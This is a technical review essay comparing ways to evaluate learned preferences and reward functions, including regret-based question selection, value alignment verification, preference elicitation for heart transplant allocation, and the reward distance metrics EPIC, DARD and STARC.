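Wilde and colleagues compared their method with the entropy method on three simulated tasks, with 10 questions per run. In Driver, an autonomous car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe its path. Extended Driver adds features such as lateral acceleration and minimum speed. The researchers ran each driving task 200 times. In Mobile, a robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas, which gives 19 weights, including one for time.

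In Driver, the path errors of 3,000 random weights fell into the few clusters described earlier. A question that separates two preferences within a cluster provides some information about the weights but almost none about how to drive.

| Task | Weight error | Path error | Mean probability of a correct answer (regret, entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | lower with entropy | about equal at the end; regret ahead from question 2 to 8 | 0.94, 0.84 |
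| Extended Driver | little progress with either | regret near 0 by question 8; entropy median about 0.05 at question 10 | 0.96, 0.92 |
| Mobile | equally poor with both | regret near 0 in almost all runs after 5 questions; entropy mean still about 0.15 at question 8 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Mobile gives the strongest support for judging by behaviour. The two methods did not differ in weight error, but the robot usually took the best route with the regret method and often didn't with the entropy method. In Driver, the entropy method learned more accurate weights but didn't produce better driving. Measuring path error does favour the regret method, which is designed to reduce it. The choice of candidate paths probably mattered less. The entropy method normally picks from random paths, but giving it optimal ones made no difference in the driving tasks, and in Mobile both methods used the same set.

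The probability of a correct answer is weaker evidence. All the users were simulated, and their chance of error shrank as the cost difference between the two paths grew. A method that looks for pairs with large cost differences will therefore tend to get more correct answers from these users by construction. It is unknown whether people also find its questions easier, and Wilde and colleagues call for a user study. Some of the simulated users also had implausible preferences, such as wanting the car not to follow the road.

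*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with real people, 18 in one and 14 in the other, but they tested only random questions and questions chosen for information gain, which is also the entropy method's aim. The paper includes maximum regret in a simulation of a driving task with ten features, where simulated users answered 20 questions with a slider that showed how strongly they preferred one path. The cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect, reached 0.86 with information gain, 0.76 with maximum regret and 0.75 with random questions. Information gain and maximum regret both earned the full reward available, while random questions earned 97% of it. Maximum regret learned the weights hardly better than random questions did, yet still found optimal behaviour. Its behaviour was no better than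 information gain's, though, so its lead in Extended Driver may not hold for every problem of that size.

The regret method's lead over information gain was much larger in a problem with more weights. In *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021) planned tours for two robots that collect data from 17 protected areas along a coast. Each area has three weights, because a second visit may be worth as much as the first, half as much or almost nothing. Finding the tours with the largest regret is NP-hard, so the program uses a bound that is easier to compute, and each question asks the user to compare their current favourite with one new plan. After 20 questions, the learned tours collected 95% of the reward of near-optimal ones, compared with 82% for information gain and 68% for random questions. Twelve questions were enough to match the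 tours planned for a user who could state the exact value of every area but not how it declines with repeated visits. The users were again simulated. The information-gain method also had only 300 samples to cover 51 weights, and its original version failed altogether on this problem, so the gap partly reflects the difficulty of sampling so many dimensions.

Engineers may want a learned preference to identify more than the best path. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer decide when two reward functions count as equivalent, such as when they rank all behaviours alike or predict the same choices. For example, if B is known to be the best of the three routes, a designer who also wants the second-best to be right must find out whether the weight on minutes is above or below 0.41, where A and C swap places.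 Ellis and colleagues report that their method outperformed information gain in a synthetic task, in an assistive robotics task where the environment changed after learning, and on real language data.

### A driving test for robots

The same standard can apply to a robot that someone else has trained. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy π ε-value aligned with a person whose reward function is R if

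V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from s under R, and V^π(s) is the value that π achieves. The difference is the policy's regret when it starts from s. Because the condition covers every state, a robot that drives well on its usual route but badly after a wrong turn doesn't qualify. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones, much as a driving test does for people.

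For exact alignment (ε = 0), every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward must also be optimal for the person's. A robot with a reward of zero everywhere fails, because it has no reason to prefer good behaviour to bad. If the robot acts optimally for its own weights w′ and shares the person's features, it is enough to check that

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best for the person there and every action b that isn't. Φ(s, a) stands for the expected discounted features of taking a in s and then following the person's optimal policy. Many of these conditions are redundant, and linear programming can remove them.

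For the balanced traveller, it is enough to test whether the robot prefers B to both A and C, which it does if its weight on minutes is between 0.3 and 4/7. Also requiring it to agree with her about A and C would make the test too strict. She prefers A to C, so a robot with a weight of 0.35, which prefers C to A, would fail even though it would still take her along B.

A tester who can only watch what a robot does in chosen states can't be sure of the result, because a robot that picks its actions partly at random may act differently next time. In small grid worlds, tests based on the robot's weights or its preferences between paths made no errors, while tests based on single actions sometimes passed misaligned robots.

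Brown and colleagues also built tests for a simulated car from a person's answers to preference questions. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions. "Correct" meant agreement with the person's true reward on a much longer list of questions, so the experiment didn't measure regret directly. In a pilot study using their own preferences, the researchers achieved an accuracy of 72% at best. They labelled a robot as aligned if one optimal trajectory looked reasonable, and they admit that this reveals little about its behaviour in states that a sensible driver rarely reaches.

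### Regret belongs to a task

The main objection is that regret is always measured on a particular task. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on behaviour is not global, whereas the angle between two weight vectors is the same on every task. Suppose a planner estimates the balanced traveller's weight on minutes as 0.31. On the original map, it sends her along B, with no regret. In another town, the choice is between a route of 10 minutes and 9 points and one of 14 minutes and 7 points. The planner picks the slower route, which gives a regret of 1.0.

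They reply that regret should be measured in several test scenarios as well as the one used for learning. In the 2020 driving experiments, the path error in one scene was a far better guide to other scenes than the weight error was, though neither helped in Mobile. Brown and colleagues suggest the equivalent for verification, requiring the robot to meet the conditions for every environment on a list. In the second town the weight must be above 1/3, so only weights between 0.33 and 0.57 pass on both maps, and the estimate of 0.31 fails.

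Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward, even if the available actions and their effects differ. The proof assumes that the robot is perfectly rational and that the tester can build any environment and observe the robot's entire policy in it. Someone checking a warehouse robot has far less control and must rely on a list of ordinary tasks.

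Each task added to the list can rule out more weights, and a varied enough list would leave only the true weight of 0.5. An engineer who wants low regret on every possible map therefore has to learn the preference itself, while one whose robot will only work in a single building can stop much sooner. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't need the true reward, but they still chose to learn through a reward function because reinforcement learning researchers treat it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

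## The case for learning the preference itself accurately

Suppose the balanced traveller's true weight on minutes is 0.5, and one planner estimates it as 0.35 and another as 0.52. Both send her along B, so we can't tell them apart by testing their behaviour on today's map. If the city then closes B, the first planner switches to C, with a regret of 1.5, while the second switches to A, now her best route.

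Low regret on today's options doesn't guarantee low regret on tomorrow's, because the available options change. Accurate weights can score any set of options with the same features. Regret is never more than the straight-line distance between the weights times the spread of the features, so the estimate of 0.52 gives her a regret of at most 0.35 on any map whose routes are no further apart than A and C. For the estimate of 0.35, the limit is 2.6.

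### Measuring accuracy by an angle

The usual measure of accuracy is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights ŵ and the true weights w:

alignment = (ŵ · w) / (‖ŵ‖ × ‖w‖)

The alignment of two preference vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The fast and calm travellers have an alignment of 0.47, and the balanced traveller has an alignment of 0.86 with each of them. The angle-based weight error given earlier for these travellers is half of one minus the alignment. The limits of 0.35 and 2.6 use the straight-line distance between the vectors instead.

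Wilde and colleagues trace the alignment measure to earlier methods that choose questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights. One method rules out as much as possible of the set of weights that still fit the answers, and another maximises the expected information gain. Alignment suits these methods because it measures what they try to improve, and its value doesn't depend on the task. However, unless alignment is exactly 1, it doesn't tell an engineer how well the robot will behave. It also requires the true weights, which are available only in simulation, so with real people researchers check how well the learned weights predict answers to new questions.

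Alignment also depends on the units. Measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes raises the alignment of the fast and calm preferences from 0.47 to 0.998, although the best routes under them still differ. An engineer therefore has to put the features on sensible scales before computing alignment, for example by making each run from 0 to 1 over its plausible range.

### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

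The United States ranks patients waiting for lung transplants by a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency and distance from the donor, and is considering the same system for hearts. To set the weights, officials asked members of the public which of two attributes should matter more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this approach confuses means with ends, because people know what they want a transplant system to achieve but can't easily work out which ranking of patients would achieve it.

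Respondents compare the results of two hypothetical policies for the whole country. In one example, policy A gains 9.7 years of life per donated heart, with 2,324 deaths a year on the waiting list and 626 transplants for patients from deprived communities. Policy B gains 10.4 years, with 1,632 deaths and 572 such transplants. Respondents also see three other outcomes and answer A, B or "too close to call".

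The two policies in a question don't have to be achievable. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the achievable outcomes change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice, so they want weights that apply to whatever policies become available. They also want to combine the views of many people, which they can do by averaging weights but not by averaging each person's favourite policy.

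### Narrowing down the weights in two phases

The method assumes that a person's utility for a policy is a weighted sum of six outcomes, each rescaled so that more is better. The questions use outcome profiles of length 1, and the program also scales the learned weights to length 1.

In the first phase, the program tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far. It finds a central point of this set and constructs two profiles that would tie under those weights. The profiles differ in the direction where the weights seem most uncertain, so either answer rules out a large part of the set. This works well in practice, but it can stall, and no one can predict how many questions it will take. The program therefore ends this phase after 30 questions, or earlier if the remaining set is small enough.

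The second phase uses the fact that, among profiles of length 1, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as her weights, so finding her favourite profile also finds her weights. The program draws a random sample from a fine grid of profiles, and the respondent ranks the sample through pairwise comparisons. The program then discards every profile that can't beat the current favourite under any weights consistent with her answers. It repeats these steps until only a few profiles are left, and the respondent picks her favourite in a last round of comparisons.

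If there are d features and the learned weights must be within a distance ε of the true ones, the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε))

plus the questions in the first phase. No method that uses such comparisons can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than the order of d × log(1/ε). The lower limit comes from counting. With six features and ε = 0.05, there are roughly 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sets of weights to tell apart. Each answer has three possible values, so it takes at least 14 answers to separate them, ignoring constant factors. These limits depend on the weighted sum. If utility could be any function that never falls when an outcome improves, finding the best outcome for just two people could take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of features.

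Zilberstein and colleagues compared methods on simulated respondents with six features. Random questions didn't reach the required accuracy within 250 questions. The second phase alone needed more than 100 for the stricter targets, and the first phase alone needed up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer than either, and fewer than a method that chooses questions by minimax regret. Attribute-wise binary search was about as quick, but it was less accurate when answers contained random errors. In that case, the combined method's weights were 30% closer to the truth.

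The method's error rose to as much as 0.35 when the simulated respondents misjudged utilities by up to 0.1. That is seven times the target of 0.05 and corresponds to an alignment of about 0.94. The proof that the method reaches its target assumes that respondents never make mistakes.

### The answers of 26 respondents

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited respondents from academic communities. The 26 who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up after an average of about 8 questions, and the researchers excluded them.

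Each of the 26 then answered ten random questions as a check. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". The second figure rose to 93.6% when the researchers also disregarded wrong predictions where the two utilities differed by no more than 0.1.

The remaining 6.4% matter for the claim of accuracy. If a respondent always answers according to fixed weights, and the learned weights are within 0.05 of them, predictions can be wrong only when the options differ in utility by about 0.07 or less. Some answers must therefore have been inconsistent or have followed something other than a weighted sum. The program reached its target of 0.05 on the assumption that neither happened, so the true error for real people is unknown.

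The researchers also gave language models the answers of the 13 respondents who had written explanations, along with those explanations. The best model predicted 79.2% of the check answers, compared with 82.3% for the learned weights. The researchers take this as support for the weighted sum, but the difference is only four answers out of 130.

### Scoring the current policy by the elicited weights

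The 26 sets of weights were then averaged, and the result was used to judge four ways of allocating hearts. The current policy sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance. A simple alternative gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The optimised policy is a neural network trained to imitate the choices of a program that worked out the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of those months. The benchmark is a similar program with full knowledge of the test period, April to December 2019.

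| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
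| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight optimum | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Measured as a difference, regret is 0.158 for the current policy and 0.025 for the optimised one. Part of that 0.025 may be unavoidable, because the benchmark uses information about every donor and patient before they arrive, which a real policy can't do.

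The policies are evaluated using the average weights of 26 people from academic communities, 14 of whom held doctorates, rather than those of patients, surgeons or the public. The respondents disagreed a good deal, and the weight on survival without a transplant averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The optimised policy also has an advantage because it was designed for the same weights used to evaluate it. Someone who cared only about how far hearts travel would prefer the current policy.

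Most of the improvement also depends on predicted survival. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a different heart, so the simulation uses statistical survival models to estimate the life years gained. With the ranges Zilberstein and colleagues use to rescale the outcomes, the optimised policy beats the current one by 0.133, and life years account for about 0.12 of that. If the models overstate the gains from the transplants the new policy favours, its advantage shrinks.

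The ratio of 0.66 is less informative than the regret because it depends on where each scale starts. Survival without a transplant is almost the same under all four policies, but it adds about 0.21 to every utility because its scale starts at 50%. If that scale started at 87%, the current policy's ratio would be 0.39 and the optimised policy's 0.90, but their regrets would still be 0.158 and 0.025.

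### When low regret implies accurate weights

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a regret bound for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another, but they also describe a set of options for which low regret does guarantee accurate weights. Suppose the options are all the vectors of length 1 with no negative entries, and let u be the true weights and û the estimate, also scaled to length 1. The best option for u is u itself, with a utility of u · u = 1. A planner working from û picks û, which has a utility of û · u under the true weights. The regret is therefore

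1 − û · u

The squared distance between the two vectors is

‖û − u‖² = û · û − 2 û · u + u · u = 2 − 2 û · u

which is exactly twice the regret. So

regret = ½ ‖û − u‖²

A regret of at most 0.00125 means the estimate is within 0.05 of the true weights. Regret also equals one minus the alignment, because the cosine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. A policy optimised for the fast preference and evaluated under the calm one would have a regret of 0.53, as would the reverse.

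On this set, every preference has its own best option, so any error in the weights changes what the planner picks. On the three-route map, however, B is best for every weight on minutes between 0.3 and 4/7, so zero regret only narrows the weight to that range. How well a test of behaviour measures the preference therefore depends on how finely its options separate one preference from another. Zilberstein and colleagues used the equality in their simulations to run the minimax-regret method until it met the same accuracy target as the other methods.

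### Respondents torn between priorities

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study internal pluralism, in which a person holds several priorities that can conflict. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers. A researcher who makes the respondent choose may learn little about how she weighs family against the number of lives.

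Suppose a decision rule's score is a weighted sum of its scores on several priorities, where the weights sum to 1 and any two rules' scores on the same priority differ by at most 1. Let e be the L1 error of the estimated weights, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the individual weights. A lemma states that the rule that is best under the estimated weights has a regret of at most 2e under the true weights. This is because replacing one set of weights with the other changes any rule's score by at most e, so the estimate can overestimate the chosen rule's score by up to e and underestimate the truly best rule's score by up to e.

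The lemma holds for any class of rules, so someone who expects the options to change can still rely on it. The limit on each regret can also be halved to e. This is because the two regrets between a pair of preferences add up to the difference in weights times the difference in features, and no feature differs by more than 1 here.

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose one of two candidates even when undecided. They used five features and 40 random sets of true weights, and the learning program assumed that hard comparisons produce only ordinary random noise. The L1 error in the learned weights was 14% to 24% of its maximum of 2. To measure regret, they had the program pick one of five candidates, as it might when deciding who should receive a kidney. The regrets below are shares of the difference between the best and worst choice.

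| How the person settles a hard comparison | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The worst cases support learning the weights accurately. For someone who favours candidates like themselves, the learned rule loses 39% of what is at stake on one set of candidates, a loss that an average over random candidates does not reveal. The average regrets instead support judging by behaviour, because the typical decision was nearly optimal even though the weights were well off. Average regret also closely followed the cosine between the vectors.

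Letting people report that they are undecided can reduce the error. In simulations with a moderate level of indecision, the L1 error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions when people had this option. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even when people settled hard comparisons exactly as the program assumed. The simulated people reported their indecision faithfully, but real respondents might use the option to avoid thinking.

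Some priorities don't show up in such comparisons. Suppose a person wants two people to receive equal shares over two decisions. Neither choice in the first decision is more equal on its own, because equality also depends on the second decision, so her answers to separate questions reveal only her other concerns. If she puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring her family, the program learns only that she favours her family. It then gives everything to her relative, which results in a regret of 0.85, close to the worst possible. The questions about heart transplants avoid this particular problem because they are about the results of a whole policy, including how often disadvantaged patients receive a heart.

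### Distinctions that never change behaviour

Critics object that learning the preference accurately takes up people's time with distinctions that don't change what a planner does. In the ten-feature driving task of Wilde and colleagues, the learned behaviour was already optimal while the weights were still inexact, so further questions could have improved only the weights. In the heart study, the policy based only on life years, one of the six outcomes, has a utility of 0.430, and using all six weights adds just 0.011. Nearly half of the people who started the survey gave up before the end, so adding questions risks losing more respondents.

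The reply is that the value of a distinction depends on which options are available. The gap of 0.158 between the current policy and the hindsight optimum comes mostly from life years. That is no longer true once a policy gains about ten years per heart. The hindsight optimum gains slightly fewer life years than the policy that considers only life years, so its entire lead of 0.036 over that policy comes from the other five outcomes. A health service that had already adopted the life-years policy would need the weights of those five outcomes to decide what to improve next.

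Extra precision also takes few additional questions in principle. By the same counting argument, halving the target error with six features multiplies the number of weight vectors to tell apart by 2⁵, or 32, which takes at least three or four more answers. Zilberstein and colleagues' method comes fairly close to this minimum when answers are consistent. When they aren't, the inconsistency may limit accuracy long before the number of questions does, and a target distance of 0.05 is then more precise than the answers can support.

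## The case for a distance between reward functions that bounds regret

Weight error makes sense only when both preferences are weights on the same features. Many learned rewards are neural networks, whose parameters can't be matched one by one to a person's priorities. Some researchers therefore directly compare the reward functions, which score every step an agent could take, and look for a distance between them that puts an upper limit on regret.

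Engineers also want to compute this distance without training a policy. They usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It is slow, and if the policy behaves badly, the engineer can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed.

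### Rewards that look different but rank policies alike

The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards or weights is the obvious choice, and it can be badly misleading. Multiplying the fast traveller's weights by ten gives (8, 2), which is 7.4 away from the original even though it ranks all routes the same way. The calm weights are only 0.85 away from the original, but they reverse the ranking of the three routes. If we shrink the fast weights to a thousandth of their size, they are 0.0016 away from their own negatives, which rank every set of routes in the opposite order.

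Potential shaping causes the same trouble. Engineers often add small rewards for progress, because an agent learns slowly if it earns nothing until it reaches the goal. In potential shaping, every state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and the reward for taking action a in s and arriving in s' becomes

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Suppose a bridge has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Without discounting, a robot earns 5 points for driving onto the bridge and loses 5 for leaving it, so it gains nothing by driving back and forth. With discounting, the added terms over an endless run cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

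Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the actions do and wherever the agent starts. Adding any other kind of term changes which policies are optimal for some reward and some environment. A useful distance should therefore be zero between equivalent rewards.

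### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which has two steps. The first replaces each reward function by a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The capital letters S, A and S' stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. A high potential at s' raises the reward for arriving there but lowers the rewards for leaving, so adding the average reward for leaving s' cancels the potential's effect. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the effect of the potential at s, and the last term removes any constant.

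For example, suppose two places, X and Y, have potentials of 0 and 10, there is no real reward anywhere, and γ = 0.9. Shaping then gives 9 points for moving from X to Y, −10 for moving back, −1 for staying at Y and 0 for staying at X. If both places are equally likely in the random draws, the standard version of the reward for moving from X to Y is 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0. The other three rewards also become zero, because the original reward consisted only of shaping.

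The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over steps drawn from a coverage distribution, which is a set of probabilities that the engineer chooses for the possible steps. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between them:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the size of the rewards does not affect the distance. The distance is also the same in both directions. Unlike regret, the distance between two rewards never exceeds the sum of their distances to any third reward.

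Gleave and colleagues prove that if one policy is optimal for R_A and another for R_B, the regret of the second under R_A is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution includes what the two optimal policies do. At any time, neither policy may take a step with more than K times the probability that the step has in the coverage distribution. If one of them takes a step with no coverage at all, no K is large enough and the guarantee is lost.

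### A reward built to fool the measure

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass must get round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards from numerical labels, from comparisons between trajectories, and from demonstrations with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They also designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table lists each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true return of policies trained on it.

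| Reward | Random actions | Expert's actions | Mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances rank the four learned rewards in the same order in every column, and that order matches the order of the returns. Mirage seems almost perfect in the first two columns, because neither random actions nor the expert's actions often lead to the misleading spot. A policy trained on Mirage does go there and performs about as badly as the worst learned reward. The problem shows up under the mixture, since the expert's actions carry the agent round the wall and the random ones make it wander.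 Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, gives information only about the steps it tests.

A simpler alternative is to correlate the total rewards of whole episodes. In another task, where the agent's starting point varied, this gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The totals no longer match because shaping changes each one by an amount that depends on where the episode starts.

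### DARD: keep to steps that can happen

EPIC's standard version draws the states before and after a step independently, so it includes steps that can't happen, such as a home robot jumping across a room. A learned reward has never seen such a step during training, and the value it gives may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to draw next states that are likely to follow from the current one. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

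R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

where S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' one that could follow s'. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are much closer together than in EPIC. As before, the distance is the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards.

In a simulated robot-arm task called Reacher, policies trained on a reward learned from labels earned an average return of 82.3, while policies trained on one learned from comparisons earned 32.8. With coverage from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the comparison-based reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165, than the label-based reward, at 0.182. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one, but such a small gap gives little indication of how much the returns differ. DARD also works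 less well when neighbouring steps all have similar rewards, because noise in the learned reward can then outweigh the differences it measures.

Wulfe and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't affect DARD, but they give no regret bound. A low DARD value is therefore evidence, but not a guarantee, that two rewards lead to similar behaviour.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe another change that preserves the ranking of policies. Suppose a road with a fixed toll of 2 switches to an even chance of charging 0 or 4. The expected toll is still 2, so the value of every policy stays the same. They call this kind of change S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Two reward functions rank all policies alike in an environment exactly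 when they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

EPIC doesn't remove S'-redistribution, which can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose two drivers rank all routes in opposite orders, but both get a huge reward for arriving in sunshine and a huge penalty for arriving in rain. If each kind of weather has a probability of one half on every route, the weather doesn't affect which route either driver should choose. But it dominates the correlation EPIC uses, so the EPIC distance between the drivers' rewards can be almost zero even though each driver's best route is the other's worst. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment. EPIC's own bound still holds for them, but only because it grows with the overall size of the reward, including the part that no policy can influence.

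Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, the STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, each computed in three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Convert each reward function to a standard form that removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π, such as acting at random, and compute c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S')] − V^π(s), where V^π(s) is the value of following π from s. The result is how much the agent gains by taking action a once before following π, compared with following π from the start.
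2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, for example its length as a vector or the gap in value between the best and the worst policy. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure. Take an ordinary distance, such as the straight-line one, between the two normalised rewards.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

### Worst-case regret over pairs of policies

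Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of policy π under R₁ and R₂. Suppose someone who relies on R₂ replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ for which J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). This may lower the value under R₁, with a loss of J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). The worst-case regret is the largest loss over all such pairs of policies. The cross-evaluated regret in the earlier examples is the loss in the special case where π₁ is optimal for R₁ and π₂ is optimal for R₂.

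Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all R₁ and R₂ and every pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

They call it complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

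Completeness also requires d to be zero when both rewards value all policies equally. The bracketed term is the gap in value between the best and worst policies under R₁, so both conditions concern regret as a share of that gap. U and L depend on the environment and the metric, but they are the same for all pairs of rewards.

All STARC metrics are sound and complete. The upper bound resembles Flanigan and Si's lemma for weights. If two normalised rewards differ by at most δ on any step, the value of any policy differs by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the loss on the normalised scale is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues construct two policies that tie under R₂ but not under R₁. The loss they can guarantee grows with the angle between the rewards, measured after removing everything that no policy can affect.

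Any two distances d₁ and d₂ with both properties are therefore equivalent up to constants. The worst-case share lost is at least L₁ × d₁ and at most U₂ × d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the limit in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that substantial improvements on STARC should not be expected. That seems right for the form of the guarantee, but the constants may be large, and two equivalent distances can still differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward.

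### The three travellers again

We can compute the Pearson distance from the costs of the three routes. For A, B and C, these are (9.8, 11.4, 16.4) for the fast traveller, (9.5, 9.0, 11.0) for the balanced one and (9.2, 6.6, 5.6) for the calm one. With equal weight on each route, the correlation is 0.89 between fast and balanced, −0.53 between balanced and calm, and −0.86 between fast and calm. If we treat the choice of route as a single action and use straight-line distances, the STARC metric based on random choice is exactly twice the Pearson distance, so the numbers below can be used for both.

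| Pair | Pearson distance | Regret in each direction | Regret as a share of the range | Worst-case share over pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and balanced | 0.24 | 1.6 under fast, 0.5 under balanced | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Balanced and calm | 0.87 | 2.0 under balanced, 1.0 under calm | 1, 0.28 | 1, 1 |
| Fast and calm | 0.96 | 6.6 under fast, 3.6 under calm | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A calm traveller loses 0.28 of her range when the planner treats her as balanced, and a balanced traveller loses 0.25 when it treats her as fast. These losses are similar, but the distance between the reward functions is 0.87 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

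The distance depends on how two preferences compare all the routes, while regret depends only on the best ones. Balanced and calm disagree about C, which is worst for balanced and best for calm. This does little harm to a calm traveller if the planner picks B, which is balanced's favourite and her second choice. But the balanced preference also favours a switch from C to A, which would make her lose 3.6, the full difference between her best and worst routes. Fast and balanced disagree only about the order of A and B. If policies can choose routes at random, the worst-case share for this pair rises to 0.43, still well below 1.

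The distance also gives each pair a single number, so it can't show that the regret between balanced and calm is twice as large in one direction as in the other. An engineer who knows that the planner will always find the optimum on a fixed map should compute the regret itself. The distance is more useful when training may stop early or the best route may close.

### Tests on random problems

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures correlate with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric that uses the same straight-line distance. Measuring lengths and distances by the sum of absolute differences raised the STARC metric's correlation to 0.873. STARC's canonical form gave a higher correlation than EPIC's in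 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and distance.

Even a correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. One likely reason, which the three travellers illustrate, is that the experiment measured regret only between optimal policies, whereas the metrics respond to disagreement about any policies. With EPIC's canonical form, switching to one alternative norm cut the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

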